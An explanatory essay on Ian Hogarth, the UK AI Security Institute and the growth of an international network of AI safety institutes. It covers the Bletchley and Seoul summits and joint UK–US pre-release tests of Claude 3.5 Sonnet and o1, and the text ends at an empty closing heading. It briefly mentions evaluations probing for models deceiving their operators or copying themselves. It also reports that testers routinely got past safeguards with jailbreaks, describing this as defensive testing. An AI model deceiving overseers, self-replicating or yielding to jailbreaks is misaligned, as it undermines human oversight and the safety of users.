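# Ian Hogarth on the international network of AI safety institutes

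## Who Ian Hogarth is and his early case for international cooperation

Ian Hogarth is a British technology investor. Since June 2023 he has chaired the UK government's body for testing advanced artificial intelligence, which has had four names and is now the AI Security Institute. As chair, he has argued that no country can assess the risks of AI alone, and that state institutes should share their tests, evidence and standards. Institutes from several countries formed an international network to do this in November 2024. Hogarth had already been writing for five years before he became chair about how countries would compete over AI and how they might come to cooperate.

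Hogarth specialised in machine learning for his master's degree at Cambridge and in 2007 co-founded Songkick, a live-music start-up. He later turned to investing and co-founded the venture capital firm Plural. According to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), a profile from his first months in government, he had invested in more than 50 AI companies. Since 2018 he and Nathan Benaich, another investor, have written the State of AI Report, an annual survey of progress in the field. Hogarth told TIME that his conversations with founders had left him "quite uncomfortable", because he kept learning where the technology was going before any of it was public.

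He takes no pay as chair. As a condition of the post, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty at their June 2023 value and arranged to gain nothing personally from his stake in Stability AI, according to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, and some wikis wrongly give that as the date he left. The UK government's record lists him as chair under the new name from 10 February, with a term running to December 2025. He has evidently stayed on since then, as the institute's About page still listed him as chair in late November 2026.

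### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without any power to regulate them. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it can fine companies. The UK set up the first institute in November 2023. The UK government's plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers put before Parliament, gave it three jobs: evaluate AI systems, do basic research on making them safe, and share what it learned with other governments, companies and the public. It would not set regulation or certify any system as safe, and it would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. By late 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's own figures. In July 2026 the prime minister moved it into the Cabinet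 Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

An AI safety institute works mainly on frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. An evaluation is a structed test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. The UK government planned evaluations in four areas. Testers ask whether a model would give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a biological weapon. They study its effects on society, such as its power to persuade. They attack its safeguards, by hand or with automated tools, to learn where they fail. They also look for abilities that could make a model hard to control, such as deceiving the people who run it or copying itself without their help.

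Companies run these tests themselves, but to no common standard, and outsiders can't check the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, such as about weapons, that only a government holds. But when a model does nothing dangerous in a test, state testers, like private ones, can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or they failed to draw it out. Ministers conceded in the plan that evaluations might not reveal everything a model can do.

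In 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. People in any country can download the trained parameters of open-weight models, so the finding is as useful in Ottawa or Seoul as it is in London, which is a fair part of the case for sharing such work.

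### The argument of "AI Nationalism"

Hogarth published the essay *AI Nationalism* on his website in June 2018, after spending nine months giving it as a talk to researchers, investors and politicians. He predicted that progress in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data, would produce a new kind of geopolitics.

Hogarth started from how AI could upset the balance between countries. It would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might become the richest. It would change warfare through cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and an early and aggressive investor might gain military supremacy. Eventually, more general AI would speed up science. Hogarth thought this effect might be the most destabilising, and gave the example of a state whose lead in AI let it build the first viable fusion reactor.

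The gains would also be spread very unevenly. In 2018, only the United States and China had leading AI companies, seven in all, and every other country was a customer. Hogarth quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee's warning that countries unable to tax those companies might become economically dependent on whichever of the two countries supplied their software. Hogarth thought that would amount to a new colonialism.

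The second step of Hogarth's argument was that governments would respond. He listed nine measures they might take, roughly from the most common to the rarest, starting with paying for research. Blocking foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies was further down the list, and nationalising them was last. He expected governments to use the rarer measures more, and could already point to examples. France had announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and the US had blocked the $117 billion takeover of the chipmaker Qualcomm. He called the result an arms race, by which he mainly meant a contest in which the value of what a country has depends partly on its lead over the others, though he also meant it to include weapons.

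The third step is that the race speeds up AI. Large technology companies spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, and states spent far less. Hogarth thought state spending could rise abruptly, as it had for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, which went from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. If governments came to see AI in the same way, total investment might rise tenfold to a hundredfold. He granted that more money doesn't always speed up progress, but thought it prudent to assume that it would.

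Hogarth said that he did not welcome the developments he predicted. He wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the English language, under a worldwide non-profit organisation that answered to all countries. He described this as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He also thought it naive in 2018 to expect the world to move straight to such an arrangement, given the vested interests of states and companies and the weakness of international institutions.

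So he proposed an intermediate stage in which smaller countries (he named the UK, Canada, Singapore and South Korea) would build up and protect their own AI companies and institutions, to earn a say when global questions were settled. Hogarth called for a kind of "AI Patriotism", drawing on George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which is a desire for power. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether the British government should have blocked the sale, and even whether it should buy the company back. He hoped DeepMind would eventually become an international non-profit.

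### Does national strength lead to cooperation?

Most of the essay's evidence supports the first three steps. Hogarth gives a few sentences to the move from strong smaller countries to a shared global good, and states it more as a belief than as an argument, though an argument is easy to supply. A country with laboratories, researchers and a way of checking what it is told has something to offer in a negotiation, while the US and China can ignore a country with none of these. If the country is also too small to expect to win the race, it should prefer rules that bind everyone over a race that someone else wins.

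The plan also looked affordable at the time. Hogarth reckoned that the leading companies' computing costs, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, were small compared with a government's budget. Perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to cutting-edge research, and Britain and Canada had far more than their share.

Some later events fit this hopeful reading. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, describes the UK institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. That is generous in the American case, since the US announced its own institute at almost the same time. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping the UK in touch with both the US and China, though such contact is still some way short of an agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group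 of large economies to reach a deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thought that the UK could lead such an effort but needed the US and China on board. Hogarth promised smaller countries a seat at the table, and their kind of strength may not get them more than that.

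Worse, the intermediate stage could intensify the race. The steps Hogarth recommended to Britain are on his own list of AI nationalist measures. Orwell's distinction depends on motive, and other governments mostly can't see motives. If Britain had taken DeepMind back from Google, the US government would have seen a state seizing a strategic asset, whatever Britain said about patriotism. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to another, which responds in kind. Hogarth's third step adds to the problem, because if state money speeds up AI, four more well-funded countries leave less time to build the global organisation.

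A government that had spent billions building a successful national champion would have more to lose by handing it to an international body. Hogarth already thought such a body was out of reach, partly because of vested interests.

Hogarth saw at least part of this. He called nationalism a dangerous path and ended by asking for simultaneous investment in organisations that would counter it, something like the Baruch Plan but led by DeepMind and OpenAI. The Baruch Plan was the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The United States had a very strong bargaining position, as the only country with the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and both countries went on to build nuclear arsenals.

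A country adds a competitor to the AI race when it builds a national champion. Being able to test other people's models adds much less to the race and gives the country something that other governments may want. Hogarth's 2018 essay is almost entirely about national champions, but his later government job was about testing.

### The Financial Times article and the Taskforce

In April 2023 Hogarth returned to the subject in a *Financial Times* article called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". By "God-like AI" he meant AI that could escape human control or understanding and, at worst, make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He now described a race between companies more than states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) summarizes his argument that the companies know they are building something that could be highly dangerous but can't stop, and that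 their systems' abilities are well ahead of safety research.

Some of Hogarth's remedies were for the companies themselves. In Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), these are to spend more on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), collaborate instead of competing, and accept some government oversight. Governments could act together through a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that many states fund jointly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Hogarth among those who have written about the idea. CERN's founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation, and Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, points out that this status shields it from political pressure more than any national laboratory can be shielded. An AI version might develop advanced systems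 itself or work only on safety.

This is recognisably a more practical form of the global body of 2018. But it would require governments to pool their efforts, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to build up national strength first. Others took Hogarth's diagnosis much further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

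The British government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, the month before the article, and on 24 April it committed an initial £100 million to the new body. A foundation model is a general-purpose system trained on huge amounts of data, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Hogarth was not yet the taskforce's chair, and the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* reads mostly like the national stage of his 2018 plan. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities for public services, opportunities for domestic companies and a country that was "globally competitive". The only clearly international aim was for the UK to act as a "global standard bearer for AI safety".

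The emphasis had moved by 18 June, when ministers named Hogarth as chair. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government put safety research first and said the research would inform "international guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards. It is unclear how much of this was Hogarth's doing, since the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already decided to host a global summit on AI safety that autumn.

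Hogarth explained the new direction partly by cost. He told TIME that summer that Britain could not compete with companies spending $100 million on a single training run, but that safety research was much cheaper and a government could still contribute to it. In 2018 he had thought that smaller states could in theory compete head to head. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, and in November, as the summit met at Bletchley Park, the government divided the taskforce's work. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), safety research and evaluations went to the new AI Safety Institute, while the science and technology department kept the job of strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

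An institute that tests AI companies' models needs those companies to give it access. In June 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the UK "early or priority access". Two months later, Hogarth declined to tell TIME what access, if any, the government had obtained. OpenAI and Anthropic were American companies, and DeepMind was based in London but owned by Google.

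## From the Bletchley summit to the UK–US agreement of April 2024

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments there signed a declaration on the risks of AI and agreed to support an international review of the evidence. Some of them and the leading AI companies also agreed that governments should test new models before release.

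Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the declaration, as did the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accepted that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of its risks are international and so best handled through cooperation. They promised little more than to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would make its own policy.

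The testing agreement came from a smaller meeting on the second day, which China did not join. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the main AI companies. Each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated models built in its country, before and after release. If it could do so safely, it would share the results with countries where the models would be used. The companies agreed to independent tests of their next models. None of this was legally binding. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants thought that voluntary promises would eventually have to become law. Some suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before releasing them. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

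The agreement put Britain in an awkward position. Nearly all the companies on the list were American, so if each government took responsibility for the models built on its own territory, Britain's testing body would have very little to test at home. It would have to rely on the companies' goodwill or reach an understanding with the US government.

### Why Hogarth put evidence first

Hogarth set out his reasons in two progress reports, one on either side of the summit. In the first, published by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) on 30 October, he quoted a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann thought that nobody could sort technological progress into safe and unsafe channels in advance, and that the only safety available lay in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgement". Hogarth concluded that such judgement needs facts, and that his team's job was to help supply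 them. The facts would also go out of date quickly, because he expected that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could be another significant jump in ability.

Hogarth also wanted to persuade other governments. For the summit's first day, his researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. He hoped these would convince people of the need for coordinated action before companies built more capable systems. By then British officials had discussed the summit with more than 30 countries at ministerial or senior level.

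In his next progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) explained that he had also wanted to show that a government could evaluate these systems. This was uncertain when he arrived in June 2023, because the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing companies' models before release, though Hogarth did not name the models or the companies.

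Hogarth argued for the international review on the grounds that evidence becomes harder for anyone to take in as a whole as it accumulates. Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations had just discussed the review at the first meeting of its advisory panel. He called this a "global commitment to evidence" and hoped it would be one of the summit's real contributions.

Starting with evidence has a political advantage, since governments that would never agree on regulation may still agree on what a model can do. But it also gives them a respectable reason to put off harder decisions. Hogarth's use of von Neumann is a partial answer, because day-to-day judgement means acting on whatever evidence there is, but nothing agreed at Bletchley obliged anyone to act on it.

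### How the International AI Safety Report works

The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the review, which is now called the International AI Safety Report. The report summarises existing work on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. It contains no new research and makes no policy recommendations.

Participating countries advise on the report but do not control its text. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated a member of the expert panel, which comments on drafts. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio chooses the writers and tries to get the panel to agree on the wording. If he can't, he decides, and members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must also explain where and why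 experts in general disagree. The UK institute supplied the secretariat, which convenes the panel, collects its comments and helps to recruit writers.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was one of the models for these rules, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the summaries hard for them to disown but also lets them weaken the text. Unlike the panel, Bengio doesn't need their approval, so he can work faster and more freely, but governments can more easily ignore what he publishes.

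Bengio (2024) wrote in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, that Britain's agreement to the scientists' complete independence had been important to him. The panel included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department, so the review, unlike the testing agreement, kept both China and the United States involved.

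The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated panel members. But the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, declined to back it, stepping away from the broadest commitment to come out of Bletchley.

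A UN scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, now does similar work to the review. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This is probably the most serious difficulty for Hogarth's approach, and better reviews of published research can't remove it. Testing models before release can help a little, because it gives governments some of the evidence earlier.

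### The memorandum of 1 April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their countries' AI safety institutes. Such a memorandum states what governments intend to do together and is not normally legally binding. The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), uses the word "intend" throughout.

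The general aim was an "interoperable" programme of work. Tests are interoperable if they are similar enough for one institute to use or check another's results. Under the first clause, the institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, technical infrastructure and procedures.

Under the second clause, the UK and US institutes would carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This was a modest start, because testers need no special access to a public model and have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

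They would also do technical research together, partly to bring the two countries' AI safety policies closer. They promised only to "explore" staff exchanges.

The fifth clause provided for sharing information about everything the institutes did, within the limits of national law and contracts. The exception for contracts could matter a good deal, because the institutes see unreleased models by agreement with the companies, and a company that insists on confidentiality could limit what one institute tells the other.

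Finally, both governments would seek similar arrangements with other countries and work with them on international standards for safety testing.

Most of this was already in the Bletchley testing agreement, in which the governments planned secondments, joint research and shared methods. The memorandum gave two of them a more definite programme. The UK institute's own notice went further than the official summary. In *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, Donelan described an agreement to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". The summary does not mention sharing access to models, and it refers to exploring exchanges, which is much weaker than enabling transfers.

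Hogarth's part in the agreement is harder to establish, and there is no good public evidence that he negotiated its terms. When Donelan told MPs about it on 16 April, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), she named only herself and Raimondo. The official summary does not mention him either. His February progress report makes the case for sharing evidence but does not mention a coming agreement with the Americans. But he had led the institute that made Britain a useful partner, and the agreement is close to what he had been arguing for.

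### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes published their first joint test of a company's model on 19 November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October. They published a test of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

"Joint" overstates how closely the institutes worked together in these exercises. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), a report from a regulatory news service, called the testing "parallel". US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (AISI is short for AI Safety Institute) described the tests as "separate but complementary". Each institute ran its own tests during a short period of access. They worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, and gave Anthropic their initial results before it released the model.

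They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also attacked Sonnet's safeguards. For many tasks the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps on a virtual computer with software tools. In a typical hacking task, testers hid a string of characters in a target system, and the model passed if it found the string in at least one of ten attempts. The table gives the main published scores, each beside that of the best older model the institute used for comparison.

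| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes ranked the models differently on hacking. Sonnet finished one task behind the best older model in the American test (13 challenges to 14) and one task ahead in the British test (five to four of the 14 apprentice tasks). These scores are based on the percentages and task counts in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

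The American and British results differed more for o1. In the American test, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. In the British test it came behind Sonnet, although the testers put the difference within the margin of error. The second technical report, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives o1's score inconsistently, as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. Sonnet's score on the British apprentice tasks rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, when the set had 13 tasks instead of 14. A third country can't learn much from such unstable scores about which model is better at hacking.

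Still, separate tests are useful because a result is better supported when two teams reach it by partly different methods. The American testers got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The British testers used private jailbreaks as well as public ones, and they too could routinely get past the safeguards.

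Only the US institute published biology results. Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of the institute's multiple-choice questions about practical research. With specialist software, it slightly outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings on either model, though it may have shared them privately with its partner.

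The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. They had little time, and expected ordinary users to find techniques they had missed. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* explains that they adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and that a better-optimised version might score higher. The British testers could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

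### Which clauses did the institutes carry out?

The clause on joint testing is the easiest to judge. Sonnet and o1 were not yet public when the institutes tested them, so the institutes had more access than the memorandum asked for. They met its literal terms in another exercise that autumn, when they and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, said the aim was more to learn how to run tests together than to discover anything new about the model. The technical experts met every week to coordinate the work, which made it closer to a joint test in the ordinary sense than the tests of Sonnet and o1.

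The UK and US institutes carried out only part of the clause on shared evaluation methods. They built their agents in much the same way, and the US institute ran its hacking challenges for o1 on Inspect, a testing framework that the UK institute had developed. They had begun to share infrastructure, but they had not agreed on a common set of tasks, and neither could simply substitute the other's score for its own.

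The remaining promises between the two institutes are harder to check. The test reports loosely count as joint research, though each institute mostly wrote up its own work. Outsiders can't see what information the two shared, and the promise was only to explore staff exchanges, which a few conversations would have satisfied. The two governments made more visible progress on the clause about other countries. By May 2024, Hogarth's fourth progress report, from the AI Safety Institute, had announced a further partnership, this one with a route for staff to move between the partner institutes.

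## The argument for a network and the Seoul summit of May 2024

Hogarth argued for a network of institutes in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published on 20 May 2024, the day before the second global AI summit began. His argument consists of one paragraph about the network and a few supporting lines elsewhere.

The argument for a network is that no country can meet the challenge of AI alone and that policymakers need measured evidence of the risks. Hogarth called producing that evidence the institute's core work. Both points come from the end of the report, where he listed the principles of the government's AI strategy, so they are partly ministers' views that he endorsed. The proposal for the network appears earlier and reads more like his own plan. He wanted AI safety institutes "and equivalent government organisations" to form a network that would bring together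 international work on standards, testing and research. The network would divide the work more efficiently and make it simpler for AI companies to deal with several countries on testing.

Hogarth did not explain why one country couldn't manage alone, but the number of models may be part of the reason. In September 2023 he told a House of Lords committee that OpenAI's GPT-3 had once been the only model of its size and that there must now be more than 100. He expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The institute had just over 30 technical researchers by then.

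The same premises would support a treaty equally well, or the "CERN for AI" that Hogarth had written about a year earlier. A network requires much less of governments, since each keeps its own institute, staff and secrets, but they can also ignore it more easily.

### What would a network gain?

The institutes would have to agree on definitions before they could combine their work. In October 2024 Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* that governments had no common definition of a "frontier" model or of the steps involved in testing one. With shared definitions, governments would all measure risk on the same scale, and each could still decide how much to accept, as it does with cars and aircraft.

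But institutes that use the same tests will miss the same things, and a company can tune its models to a familiar test. If the UK and US institutes had used one agreed hacking test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, they would have had one ranking instead of two conflicting ones, and less reason to doubt it. A network probably needs both common methods and some independent repetition, though the repetition reduces the saving.

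To illustrate that reduction in work, suppose ten institutes want to test the same unreleased model in the four areas that the UK institute covered in April 2024: hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. If they work alone, the company negotiates ten access agreements and the institutes run 40 sets of tests, many of them nearly identical. If they share methods and results, and assign two institutes to each area so that each can check the other, they run only eight. The company gains less, because it still has to negotiate with eight institutes unless one of them negotiates for all.

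The example also shows why a network might be better than a series of agreements between pairs of countries. Connecting every pair of ten institutes would take 45 memorandums like the UK–US one, while a single common agreement could connect them all.

Real institutes are much less equal than the ten in the example. Allen and Adamson put the typical annual budget at around $10 million and the UK institute's at about $65 million. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described the UK institute as the only well-resourced one. In practice, dividing the labour would mostly mean other countries relying on Britain and, to some extent, the United States. CSIS suggested a similar arrangement, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes would take on more of the work and newer ones would contribute in specialised ways, though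 it thought late 2024 was too early to assign tasks.

A government that can read British results for free has less reason to pay for its own testers. This might be efficient, but without testers the government will struggle to judge whether the British results are any good. Hogarth was proud of having built "state capacity" in Britain, and other countries need some too, even in a network that works well.

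Some of the work can't be divided among countries. Hogarth noted in the same report that many risks come from how people deploy a model in a particular setting, so testers should also ask whether society is resilient. A model's skill at hacking is much the same in London and Ottawa, but Canada has to find out for itself whether its hospitals could withstand an attack.

Hogarth's last gain, simplicity for companies, is probably the one companies care about most. Allen and Adamson warned that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often too expensive. Microsoft helped fund their paper, and large developers would like fewer overlapping demands, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. But Allen and Adamson were writing about legal requirements. Most safety institutes can't require anything, so a company that finds ten requests tiresome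 can decline most of them.

The best reason for making access simpler is that it is voluntary, and companies are more likely to give it if doing so takes little effort. They also find it harder to refuse ten governments together than one small country. But a single point of contact could also let a company impose its conditions on all ten at once.

Anthropic's release of Mythos in April 2026 shows what can happen without a common arrangement for access. The company held the model back from the public because of its hacking abilities. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile. This was simple enough for Anthropic, but other countries could learn only what the British chose to pass on. The institute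 published findings six days after the announcement, but it shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

### What does sharing require?

One institute can use another's results only if their tests are comparable, which takes more than giving a model the same questions. Hogarth mentioned, as good news about his staff, that his institute's agent software put it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. The ranking also shows that a score depends partly on the testers. If two institutes set the same model the same hacking tasks, the one with the weaker agent software may well conclude that the model is safer. They would need to use the same agent software and tasks, and allow the model the same number of attempts.

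The institutes also have to trust each other. An institute that receives a result has to believe that the testers were competent and did not go easy on a company from their own country. The sender has to believe that the recipient will keep the result secret. A detailed finding about biological weapons could help someone make one, and a working method of getting past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the company fixes the weakness.

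Finally, the institutes need the legal freedom to pass on what companies tell them. The UK–US memorandum had already made an exception for contracts, and CSIS warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. The EU's AI Office adds a difficulty because it can fine companies. A company that is happy for British testers to find a flaw in its model may be much less willing to let them report it to the Office. Institutes could partly solve the problem by naming their partners in the original access agreement, if the company consents.

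Methods are much easier to share than results because a method need not contain any company's secrets. Hogarth's institute began by sharing methods, which is where one would expect a network to start.

### Inspect, Canada and San Francisco

On 10 May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, the software it used for its own evaluations, under an open-source licence. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and produces a score. It can test knowledge, reasoning and what a model can do autonomously. Another institute can run the same test on a different model and get a roughly comparable result.

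Hogarth saw the release of Inspect, the UK institute's evaluations platform, as a way to coordinate people who had no formal agreement with each other. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), he said that collaboration on testing needs "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations", and hoped Inspect would be a building block for other institutes. Ten days later, in the AI Security Institute report, he described coordination across borders and institutions as one of the structural challenges in AI, and open source as one way to achieve it. Donelan said in the Inspect announcement that the release cemented Britain's position as the world leader. Both could be right, since a country has a large say in how other institutes test if they use its software.

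Publishing Inspect as free software was an easy and sensible step. It required no negotiation, and the institute could still keep its more dangerous test questions secret. But free software only coordinates testing among the people who choose to use it, and Singapore had its own testing toolkit, Project Moonshot. Inspect also doesn't help anyone get access to unreleased models.

The partnership with Canada, which ministers announced on the same day as Hogarth's report, was more conventional. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) provided for staff secondments, shared priority access to Britain's new computing resource, and joint research on "systemic AI safety", which concerns the society and institutions in which people use AI. The offer of computing power is a small example of one country supplying what another lacks. The two countries had already announced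 in February that they would fund temporary exchanges for AI safety researchers, according to Buckley's *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024).

Hogarth wrote of a partnership with "the Canadian AI Safety Institute", but in May 2024 Canada had only announced that it would set one up. The two governments were agreeing on how a working institute would cooperate with a planned one. The timing was reasonable, because it is easier to design compatible methods at the start than to reconcile different ones later. But few of the institutes in the network Hogarth described were operating yet.

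The third step was an office in San Francisco, the institute's first abroad. It was due to open that summer with a team of technical staff under a research director, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. Hogarth said the office would help the institute work "hand in glove" with the Americans and recruit from a larger pool of talent. It would also bring British testers closer to the companies whose models they wanted to see. The office probably helped Britain more than it helped a network. A country with its own people in San Francisco is less reliant on a shared route to the companies, and few of the other countries could afford such an office.

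### What governments agreed in Seoul

The summit of 21 and 22 May was smaller than the one at Bletchley Park. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Sunak chaired an online meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) noted that attendance was down and said there was some merit in the complaint that the hosts had diluted the focus on safety by adding "innovation" and "inclusivity". The institutes were still prominent. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that took part in the ministers' meeting, reported that existing institutes presented their work there and that the session covered cooperation on testing.

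At the leaders' session, ten countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Others besides Hogarth had the idea of a network. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, dated 20 May, already placed the two countries' partnership within a "growing network of Institutes". On 21 May Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced that her department would help to launch a global network and bring the institutes together near San Francisco later that year. CSIS credits her with launching it. Officials must have been negotiating the Seoul statement for some time, so Hogarth was probably describing a plan that governments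 already had.

In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, Raimondo also gave a reason that Hogarth did not, which was that societies that uphold human rights should write the rules for AI. This implies a network limited to allies, whereas Hogarth's paragraph is about efficiency and would not exclude a competent institute from any country.

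The signatories were more tentative about the network than Hogarth, who wanted to build one. They stated a "shared ambition to develop" a network among "key partners", but named no members, budget or starting date. The Atlantic Council (2024) overstated this when it described their statement as establishing a network.

They came closest to Hogarth on standards, testing and research. They would promote international standards and try to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable. They might also share technical resources and create evaluations and data sets together. They agreed with him about evidence, but also wanted it to be reproducible, which he had not mentioned, so that a second team could repeat a test and get the same result. They intended to use shared assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to guide their policies.

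The governments paid less attention to dividing the work. They intended to coordinate their efforts "to maximise efficiency" and to set priorities, but none of them took on a particular task. The statement does not mention making life simpler for companies. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* reported that sixteen companies promised at the summit to take input from governments and institutes when deciding what level of risk would be unmanageable. That is useful, but it has little to do with how many governments a company must deal with before a release.

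Parts of the statement go beyond Hogarth's paragraph, such as the suggestion that governments might monitor harms and incidents involving AI and encourage good security in research. But when the governments praised the institutes' work, they mentioned only "commercially and publicly available" systems. They came closest to addressing unreleased models, which matter most to Hogarth's institute, when they acknowledged the Bletchley agreement on testing.

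The qualifying phrases weaken all of this considerably. The statement lists joint activities that the governments' steps "may include". They would share information about models "as appropriate" and evaluations "where appropriate", and would follow their own "governance frameworks" when aligning their policies. A government could share nothing and still comply with the statement. In its announcement, the UK government changed "may include" to "will include".

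The cautious wording was defensible. Several signatories had no institute yet, and those that did could not promise to hand over information that belonged to companies. A firmer text would probably have had fewer signatories or taken much longer. Still, governments could have made firmer commitments on matters they controlled. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted the institutes to formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. The statement contains neither step, although governments could have agreed to both without any company's permission.

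### Hogarth's later remarks

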